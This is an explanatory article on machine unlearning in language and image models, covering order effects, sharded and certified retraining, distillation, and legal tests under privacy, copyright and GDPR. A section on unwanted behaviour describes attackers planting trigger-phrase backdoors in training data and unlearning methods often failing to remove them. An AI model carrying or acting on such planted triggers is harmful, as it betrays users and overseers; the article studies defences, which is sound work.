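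The part of the difference that never changes is a more serious problem. In a linear model, a training example can change the weights only in the direction of its own input. Suppose a model has two weights, the forgotten example has input (1, 0) and answer 6, and the retained example has input (1, 1) and answer 3. With the same penalty as before, the never-trained model has weights (1, 1).

If a model trains on the forgotten example first, it reaches (3, 0). These weights already give the right answer for the retained example, so the next stage changes nothing. Unlearning can then move only the first weight, so no local method can change the second from 0, however many steps it takes. If the forgotten example comes last, the model ends up at (3.5, 1), and moving the first weight back to 1 gives an exact match.

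So later training can build on the forgotten data in ways that unlearning with the forget set alone can't undo. The proof doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, where an example's gradient also depends on the current weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether the order matters there.

### The same data in four orders

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the order of the other three stayed the same. They then applied gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO to each model for one pass over the refusals.

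The forget score is the drop in the average log probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases. The table gives the scores for gradient ascent. The step size was smaller for the two largest models, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.893 | 14.851 | 0.475 | 5.330 | 0.119 |
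| Second | 5.341 | 7.203 | 0.330 | 10.082 | 1.368 |
| Third | 6.346 | 8.217 | 0.621 | 8.143 | 2.704 |
| Last | 0.178 | 2.920 | 0.146 | 0.547 | −0.855 |

If these are natural logarithms, the refusals became about 2,700 times less probable in the smallest Llama when it had learned them first, but only 16% less probable when it had learned them last. In Qwen 14B, they became more probable after unlearning.

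Yu and colleagues call this slow forgetting of recent material the *recency effect*. They report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their results contain two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. In the one-weight example, the effect occurs because the model that trained on B last has a smaller error on B, so gradient ascent takes smaller steps. This can't fully explain the effect in language models, because some that started with nearly identical predictions still diverged.

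The order affects more than speed. In the smallest Llama, gradient ascent lowered the probability of refusals more when the refusals had come first than when they had come third, but it changed the probability of the TOFU answers less. In some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one wording also removes another. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on two differently worded unsafe replies and a refusal to each of 40 prompts, in all six possible orders. They then had it unlearn one of the unsafe wordings. Both unsafe wordings became less probable in the two orders where the unlearned wording had come first, while only the unlearned wording did in the other four.

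These experiments compare unlearned models with one another and never measure their distance from a never-trained model. Such a model would have been easy to produce because the other three stages always came in the same order, so one extra model per base model, fine-tuned without the refusals, would have served all four versions. The results show that the same unlearning recipe has very different effects on models with different histories, but not how close a local method could get to the never-trained model if a developer tuned it for one particular model.

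The recency effect is another reason to doubt that TOFU and MUSE results apply to facts learned earlier in training. Both benchmarks test only recently learned facts, for which forgetting is usually slowest.

Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only the forget set, it works without knowing the training history, and it guarantees retrain equivalence. Their result does not cover methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or come with certificates.

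### Retraining part of the model

SISA, the sharded training method of Bourtoule and colleagues, produces an exact match only with a SISA model that was never trained on the forgotten data. A SISA model is a collection of small models and may be less accurate than one large model.

The speed-ups also depend on how many people ask for deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues measured the 4.63-fold speed-up on purchase data for eight requests, using 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices with a checkpoint saved before each slice. Sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many requests as shards. With 20 shards, 60 randomly placed requests would affect about 95% of the shards, so the developer would have to retrain almost everything. More shards would help, but *SoK* (2026) notes that the developer then has more models to train and maintain. Some later versions reduce this work by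 retraining only small add-on modules called adapters. *Unlearning in LLMs* points out that sharding can't help a developer who has already trained an ordinary model.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) trains a single model and logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete an example, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before the example was first used and repeats the rest of the run with a zero-weight dummy example in its place.

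This method reproduced every weight of a separately run reference model with 2.8 billion parameters, bit for bit, after a random 5% of the examples were deleted. That would meet even the standard that Brimhall and colleagues set for deterministic training. But all the runs used a single graphics chip with fixed software, while large models train on thousands of chips.

The experiments also show that "the model trained without the data" can refer to several different models, even when the random seeds are fixed. If the developer closes the gaps left by deleted examples, the remaining examples fall into different batches and the final weights change. Abdullah X's method matches the training run that leaves the gaps in place.

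The saving is often small. If $k$ deleted examples are scattered at random through a training run, the first appears on average after a fraction $1/(k+1)$ of the run. The developer therefore has to repeat about half the run to remove one example that was used once, and about 99% of it to remove 99 such examples.

### Certified unlearning

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, ask how accurate a model can be if it has to meet the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition of unlearning. Their results apply to losses shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. For $n$ training examples, up to $m$ deletions and a model with $d$ weights, they show that the smallest achievable excess error is roughly

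$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2 e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the error added by deletion. Retraining from scratch has the same error without the exponential factor.

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and a million training examples, of which 10,000 must be deleted. Leaving out constants, the first term is 0.000001, and deletion adds 0.0001 to the error of a retrained model. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the best possible unlearning method reduces that added error by only 0.2%. Reducing it by 90% would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 1,150, which offers no meaningful protection. So whenever the guarantee is worth having, retraining is about as accurate as any method can be. For a single article, the error that deletion adds is negligible.

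Approximate unlearning could still be worthwhile if it needed less computation than retraining, but the optimal algorithm of Regehr and colleagues includes a full retraining. It finds the best weights both with and without the forgotten data, then usually returns a random point near the weights fitted to *all* the data. To make this hard to detect, the algorithm also adds noise when nobody has asked for a deletion, so the never-trained model in the comparison is noisy too.

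A method that needs less computation continues training the original model on the retain set until it is close to the best fit. According to Regehr and colleagues' corrected analysis, this method has about the same error as retraining and saves only a logarithmic factor of computation. They leave open whether an algorithm can reach the optimal error without going through the whole data set, and what the limits are for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

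### Using unseen data as a guide

A developer without a never-trained model can still observe how the original model responds to data it has never seen. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) uses these responses as a training target for image classifiers. For each batch of images to be forgotten, its method, ReGUn, picks unseen images with the same mix of classes and averages the original model's predictions on them. It then trains the model to move its predictions on the forgotten images toward this average, while also training on the retain set.

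The next table shows results for a vision transformer that had to forget a random 10% of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. It gives AUCs for two membership inference attacks, where 50% is chance. The average gap is the mean difference from the never-trained model in the stronger attack's AUC and in accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets. AMUN, which trains on slightly altered versions of the forgotten images, had the second-smallest average gap.

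| Model | Accuracy, forget set | Accuracy, test set | AUC, stronger attack | AUC, simpler attack | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 61.0% | 86.4% | 94.7% | 19.6 |
| Never-trained | 59.5% | 59.3% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 0 |
| AMUN | 53.0% | 51.1% | 55.4% | 51.9% | 5.9 |
| ReGUn | 63.3% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 45.5% | 3.1 |

ReGUn comes very close to the never-trained model on the stronger attack, but its test accuracy is 6.6 points lower. The forgotten images also score as less familiar than new ones on the simpler attack, which is a sign of over-unlearning. On CIFAR-10 with the same share of forgotten images, AMUN had a smaller average gap than ReGUn (1.5 versus 2.0).

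The target is crude because every image in a batch gets the same one. For a random batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, this target, the average prediction, will be close to 10% for each class, whether an image shows a cat or a truck. A model never trained on the forgotten images still classifies 94% of them correctly. Training on the retain set has to counteract this target, so the result depends on the balance between the two.

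This may also explain why the results for randomly chosen images stayed about the same when Mirlach and colleagues took the averages from an actual never-trained model instead of the original. Using the never-trained model gave better results only when the forget set was an entire class.

ReGUn takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, since each step needs one extra run of the model on the unseen images. But it requires the retain set and comparable unseen data, and it has no guarantee. Mirlach and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers.

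### Distilling into a fresh model

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used it to create a best case for unlearning. They pretrained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a never-trained counterpart on only the English text. They then trained the original model to copy the never-trained model's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

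When both models were then trained on Korean, the original model learned it much faster than the never-trained model, even though their outputs had matched. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the never-trained model. The knowledge that sped up relearning was evidently in the original weights, and copying outputs neither removed it nor passed it on to the new student.

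The researchers then used unlearned models as teachers instead of the never-trained one. They applied gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt (which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set) and distilled the result into a fresh model. In some cases, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data, but it did less well when the teacher was poor. In an arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was supposed to still be able to solve, compared with 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

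Training a fresh student takes a lot of computation, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model itself, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is completely fresh. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but the repair longer.

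At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining. This saves little computation compared with the NeurIPS competition, which set a limit of about 20%. UNDO saves more on labelling, because the developer has to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

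The results were weaker when UNDO was used to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from Gemma 2 2B, an existing model. UNDO made relearning harder but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 4.88 points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, using text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

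A student that relearns slowly can still answer differently from a never-trained model, because it copies its teacher's faults. With a MaxEnt teacher, those faults could include garbled text, such as the text Yuan and colleagues got from similar training on TOFU.

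## Is matching a never-trained model the right test of removal?

Developers can rarely match a never-trained model at a reasonable cost, so it matters whether the woman in the Wikipedia article would get what she wanted if one of them did. The case for the criterion rests on three premises:

1. Removing data from a model means undoing the effect of having trained on them.
2. A never-trained model carries no such effect.
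3. A model that nobody can tell from a never-trained one carries no such effect either.

If all three are true, a model that passes the comparison is free of the article's influence. But passing isn't necessary for removal, because a model free of that influence can still fail for unrelated reasons, such as an extra round of fine-tuning on recipes.

### What should removal undo?

Yoon and colleagues defend the first premise and want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it. They argue that a forget set determines what the result should be, while a request to forget a topic doesn't. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital, and two developers could reasonably decide differently.

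Yoon and colleagues' best example is a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and later has to remove them. A model that refused every question in that collection would pass many existing tests. But training on the solutions also made the model better at reasoning about other problems, an improvement they call a *derived capability*. Under the first premise, the model has to lose this capability too, unless a model never trained on the solutions would have it anyway.

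Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, think that most people care about something else. They ask whether you would prefer a model that never trained on your data but may still reveal something private about you, or one that did train on them but comes with a guarantee that it won't. They choose the guarantee. In their proposal, $a = 1$ if an answer passes some chosen check and $a = 0$ if it fails, and an unlearned model has to satisfy

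$$\Pr_{\text{retain}}(a = 1) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{\text{forget}}(a = 0) \ge \beta.$$

If the check is whether the answer is correct, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.99$ mean the model must be right at least 95% of the time on retained material and wrong at least 99% of the time on forgotten material. The definition doesn't refer to a never-trained model.

Setting $\beta$ too high can require over-unlearning, which could reveal that the forgotten data was in the training set. In the invented example with 20 questions about the woman, the never-trained model gets 4 right, so it is wrong 80% of the time. Any $\beta$ above 0.8 then requires the unlearned model to do worse than one that never saw her article. The formula also suits some checks better than others. If the check is whether an answer is harmless, the second condition, read literally, requires harmful answers on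 the forget set.

Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding information is often enough. But they object to calling it unlearning, because it leaves derived capabilities in place and may fail when someone rewords a question.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, also want stricter terminology, but they reserve *unlearning* for a different goal, that of removing a whole concept or behaviour. The forget set $S$ is only a sample of it, so the reference is a model trained without $S^{\text{full}}$, every example of that behaviour in the training data. They use *untraining* for matching a model trained without $S$ alone.

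A data set of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. Suppose the forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognizes the two circles because it learned about circles from the many others in the data. After unlearning, it recognizes neither circles nor stars. Both goals use a retrained model as the reference, so the dispute is about which data to leave out of the retraining.

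### Does a never-trained model carry no effect?

The second premise is true by construction, as long as the forget set contains every copy of the data. Retrained models can complete deleted passages from near-duplicates, and the same thing happens with images. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It draws a recognizable Mickey Mouse when prompted, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Alkhatib and colleagues also generated SpongeBob with a CommonCanvas model.

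Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that matching a never-trained model fails as a test when people need it most, because the model still produces images that a rights holder could object to even when there are no unlicensed pictures left to remove. Yoon and colleagues reply that a model may use whatever it can learn from data the developer is allowed to keep. Their reply preserves the premise of the test, but the result then depends entirely on the choice of forget set. For example, a tourist can license a holiday photograph that shows Mickey Mouse, but can't license the character.

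Alkhatib and colleagues also present evidence from ImageNet. Retraining without the forgotten images reduced accuracy on them from 84% to 33%. They then had each model give a set of plausible labels instead of one, using a method designed to include the right label at least 95% of the time. These sets missed the right label for about 6% of the forgotten images before retraining and 8% after. They take this as a sign that the retrained model still covers the images it should have forgotten. But a less certain model can keep its error rate low by listing more labels, so the result doesn't show how much the retrained model could still recognize.

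### Who has to be unable to tell the models apart?

Alkhatib and colleagues also dispute the third premise. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image networks. This changed the weights by at most 2% overall but reduced accuracy by 12 to 82 percentage points. They infer that being close to a retrained model does not guarantee anything about a model's behaviour.

That is true of the distance between two sets of weights, but the (ε, δ) definition they criticize instead limits how much more often any test can flag unlearned models than never-trained ones. One such test is whether accuracy has collapsed. If unlearning regularly produced broken models and retraining never did, ε and δ couldn't both be small. Alkhatib and colleagues also object that a developer can forge the training log. That makes a match harder to prove to outsiders, but it doesn't change what a match would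 mean.

Under the third premise, the right response to a request is sometimes to do nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues use a *memorization score*, the probability that a model gets an example right if it trained on that example, minus the probability if it didn't. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score, because no model would guess that label without training on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained with the woman's article name her home town 62% of the time and models trained without it do so 60% of the time. The score is then 0.02. If the article has equally little influence on everything else, the original model already matches the never-trained one.

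For the same reason, a developer who trained with strong differential privacy could leave the model unchanged after a request to delete one record, though the guarantee gets weaker as requests add up. The woman might not like hearing that her request required no change, but her article would have had almost no effect on the model.

### Four hard cases

The four models below, all invented, show where removing the article and protecting the woman come apart.

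| Model | Matches in its answers | Matches in its weights | Can someone get the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has lost the knowledge but refuses conspicuously | No | No | No |
| Guesses normally but has the knowledge inside | Yes | No | Yes, with access to the weights |
| Never trained on the article but deduces a fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never trained on the article and invents facts | Yes | Yes | No, but they get false ones |

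A developer could retrain a model without the article and then teach it to decline every question about the woman. Nobody could recover the article from this model, because its weights never depended on the text. But anyone who compared its responses to questions about her and about similar people could tell it apart from a never-trained model, so removing the content doesn't require a match. DETER's models also fail to match, because they have extra resistance to learning medicine. A defender of the criterion could answer that the developer removed the facts but, in a strict sense, left a sign that they were there, since nobody would have added the refusal if the article had never been used.

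Matching a never-trained model's answers is not enough to show removal. In the distillation experiment with English and Korean text, a copy of the original model was trained to imitate the never-trained one. It gave almost the same outputs but relearned Korean much faster. *BLADE* is a more extreme example because it changes the model only through small add-on modules. Switching them off restores the original model, which the paper lists as a practical benefit. If the developer keeps the weights private, the woman has to trust that nobody will switch the modules off. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that output guarantees don't protect the weights and leave that problem to a separate line of research.

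Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's data. A user gives it public information about her, such as her address and demographic details, and asks about her health. The model correctly infers her condition from what it learned about many similar people. An unlearned model that matched it perfectly would make the same inference.

*BLADE* shows that a model never trained on the forgotten material can still leak it. On a copyright benchmark, an AI judge scored how much each model leaked, from 0 to 2. The original model scored 1.50, the never-trained model 0.96 and BLADE's model 0.04.

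When asked about a fictional author's parents, TOFU's never-trained model made up an answer, saying they were a doctor and a military officer. It could also invent facts about a real person. Yoon and colleagues consider this an expected result of removing information and not an objection to the criterion, since unlearning doesn't promise accuracy. A woman who asked a company to stop talking about her may disagree if its chatbot now tells people false things about her. Bogen and colleagues note that a wrong guess about someone's health may still violate that person's privacy.

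Matching the weights of a never-trained model is therefore enough to remove what the article contributed, but a developer can also remove that content without matching them. Comparing the two models can't settle whether people can still get information about the woman, true or false, from the chatbot.

### Refusing or guessing

*BLADE* favors obviously uninformative answers. When asked who was arrested for the murders at the start of a Harry Potter novel, its model answered "197" instead of "Frank Bryce", and nobody will mistake "197" for a fact.

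The same results show that BLADE's model is far from matching the never-trained model. On TOFU's 10% forget set, BLADE's model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.009, compared with 0.116 for the never-trained model. Its ROUGE score was 0.04, compared with 0.38. *BLADE* combines these two numbers with the model's general usefulness into one score, which is 0.80 for BLADE's model and 0.68 for the never-trained model. That score therefore ranks BLADE's model above the never-trained model, even though matching the never-trained model would be the best possible result of removal.

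BLADE's PrivLeak values on TOFU's three forget sets were between +50% and +88%. The paper counts any positive value as no leakage, but under MUSE's rule these values mean strong over-unlearning. If the never-trained model's AUC is about 0.5, a PrivLeak of +88% corresponds to an AUC of 0.94, which would make the forgotten text easy to pick out. (The figure is rough because *BLADE* combines six attacks into one value.)

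A refusal is honest with users but may reveal that the person asked for removal, while a guess hides her request but misleads users. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the model refuses in general. Suppose one in 10,000 obscure people has asked for removal, and the model always refuses questions about those who have. If it also refuses questions about 30% of other obscure people, the probability that a person it refuses to discuss asked for removal is only about 1 in 3,000. If it refuses questions about 0.1% of the others, the probability is about 1 in 11.

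A developer could avoid this choice by training the chatbot to decline personal questions about *all* private individuals, and then comparing the unlearned model with a never-trained model that has had the same training. A refusal about the woman would no longer stand out, and the chatbot wouldn't invent parents for her. But the chatbot would be less helpful, and the developer would have to decide who counts as a private individual. Alkhatib and colleagues point out that the narrower approach of giving every forgotten question the same fixed answer makes those questions easy to identify.

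### Privacy

Matching a never-trained model is a suitable test when the woman objects to the *use* of her data. If the problem was that she never consented, Bogen and colleagues think retraining without her data may be enough. Later inferences about her may then be acceptable too, if they are based on data the developer had permission to use.

To train a model without a person's data, someone first has to find that data. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove a person's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures in which she is only in the background. Depending on the answer, different photographs are left out of training, so the never-trained model is different.

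If a person wants to keep a fact about her from coming out, matching a never-trained model is too weak a test, because a never-trained model may deduce the fact. She would need a limit on what the chatbot reveals, tested by people who try hard to get the information out. A limit on the average rate of disclosure isn't enough. If a chatbot reveals her address in 1% of its answers, and the answers are independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it.

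A filter that blocks her details has to store them or at least be able to recognize them. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once tried to stop the spread of intimate images by asking people to upload those images to another of its tools. So hiding a fact may require the developer to keep it, which conflicts with deleting her data.

### Copyright

Under US copyright law, matching a never-trained model can be both too weak and too strong a test. It is too weak because courts look at whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and CommonCanvas may produce such outputs without having trained on the unlicensed originals. It is too strong because copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas or facts in a work. A matching model would have to lose any facts it learned only from that work. It might also lose the ability to parody the work, which the law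 often permits.

A model retrained without an artist's work is flawed evidence in a copyright case, whether the developer or the artist relies on it. Independent creation is a defence against infringement, so a developer could try to show that the retrained model still produces a similar picture. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the training data. An artist who showed that the retrained model produces a different picture would have a somewhat stronger argument, but it would still be flawed because two models trained on identical data can give different outputs.

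Checking outputs for similarity would address infringement more directly, but no program can do this reliably because courts decide similarity case by case, without a formula. Developers can only filter the clearest copies and deal with complaints about the rest.

The criterion fits better when the complaint is that a developer profited from training without permission, as with the mathematical solutions. Matching a never-trained model would remove the improvement in reasoning that the model gained from those solutions, while a filter that blocked the solutions would leave it in place.

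### Hazardous knowledge

For dangerous knowledge, matching a model trained without the forget set is far too weak a test. The forget set is usually a sample of texts about a subject such as dangerous viruses, and a model trained without it could still learn the subject from the many other texts in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues add that some of these forget sets may not have been in the training data. In that case, removing the forget set leaves the training data unchanged ($D \setminus S = D$), and the original model would pass perfectly without any unlearning.

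The same goes for membership inference. An attack may find no sign that the model trained on the forget set even when the model still knows the subject from other texts. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore consider membership inference the wrong test for this purpose.

A model pretrained without any text on the topic is a better reference, but it isn't always safe either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, which few people would want to remove. Users can also paste the missing information into their question, and the model can reason about it as if it had never been removed.

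In another respect, the criterion is too strong. A safe model does not need to guess about viruses as a model never trained on them would, and a refusal does little harm when everyone knows the topic is off limits. If DETER's extra resistance to retraining carried over to dangerous topics, it would be an advantage, but under this criterion it would count as a failure to match.

The relevant question is how much the model helps someone cause harm. Developers can set a fixed limit on what the model can do and test whether it stays within that limit, including after hostile fine-tuning and with useful documents in the prompt. A filtered model is still a useful comparison because it shows how much of the remaining ability comes from ordinary science. Testing against a limit can't cover everything, since the outcome also depends on what the user already knows, and a harmless detail about one chemical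 reaction may be the last piece someone needs.

### Unwanted behaviour

An attacker can plant examples in the training data that make a model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. If the developer finds all of these examples, the right goal is to match a model never trained on them. Stopping the model from reciting the examples doesn't help, because the harm comes from what it learned from them. Yoon and colleagues cite tests on several kinds of attack in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour.

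If the developer finds only some of the planted examples, matching a model retrained without those examples is too weak a test, because that model would still learn the behaviour from the others. The right reference is a model trained without any of the planted examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods that assume complete knowledge of the bad data failed badly when researchers gave them only part of it. Researchers who planted the examples themselves can train the right reference model, but a developer under attack can't, and has to measure how often the trigger phrase still works.

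Other bad behaviours, such as rudeness or bias, may have been learned from millions of ordinary web pages, and nobody could say which to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours for which removing a well-defined part of the data makes sense. For the rest, a developer can only decide how the model should behave and test whether it does.

### What EU law requires

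Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. The right has exceptions, for instance when keeping the data is in the public interest or serves certain kinds of research. Machine-learning papers often assume the right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues describe this as an open question. They think requiring a company to delete a whole model because of one person's request would be an extreme reading of the law.

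The European Data Protection Board works to make regulators apply the GDPR consistently. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses when a trained model counts as anonymous, which would put its use outside the GDPR unless the developer processes new personal data. To count as anonymous, a model must be very unlikely to let anyone extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain such data by asking it questions, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that people are reasonably likely to use. They decide case by case, and a developer can't simply assert that its model is anonymous.

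This is a limit on what people can get out of the model, and it doesn't involve a comparison with a never-trained one. It would affect the four invented models differently:

- The model that lost the facts but refuses conspicuously would pass on extraction. But the EDPB also mentions membership inference as a way of learning something from a model, so a refusal that reveals the woman's presence in the training data could still be a problem.
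- The model with hidden knowledge could fail, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. How the developer releases the model matters here, since hidden facts are easier to reach if anyone can download the weights.
- The never-trained models would probably pass as far as the woman is concerned, if the developer had removed everything about her. The EDPB's conditions protect people whose data went into the training. If a user types in her address to find out about her health, though, the company running the chatbot may be processing personal data again.
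- If other documents about her remain in the training data, false statements don't get the developer off the hook. The EDPB explicitly includes inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred.

The opinion does mention retraining as a possible remedy. If a developer trained on personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase part of the data set. If erasing only the unlawfully used part isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole data set or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. Before ordering either, they may consider whether the developer could correct the violation by retraining, and they can consider the cost and technical difficulty.

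The EDPB also suggests safeguards that go beyond what the law requires. For example, developers could let people report that a model has repeated their data, and could then reproduce the problem and try unlearning techniques. The EDPB mentions methods that "remove or suppress personal data" without preferring either.

There is a precedent for suppression in a 2019 ruling by the EU's top court on removing links from Google's search results for a person's name. As Bogen and colleagues describe the ruling, Google had to remove such links from the EU versions of its search engine, but it didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. It also had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching those links by searching for the name.

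If the woman complained to a regulator, a good TOFU or MUSE score would be weak evidence in the developer's favor. These scores are averages over many people or articles, and the regulator would want to know whether someone could still get *her* data out of the model.
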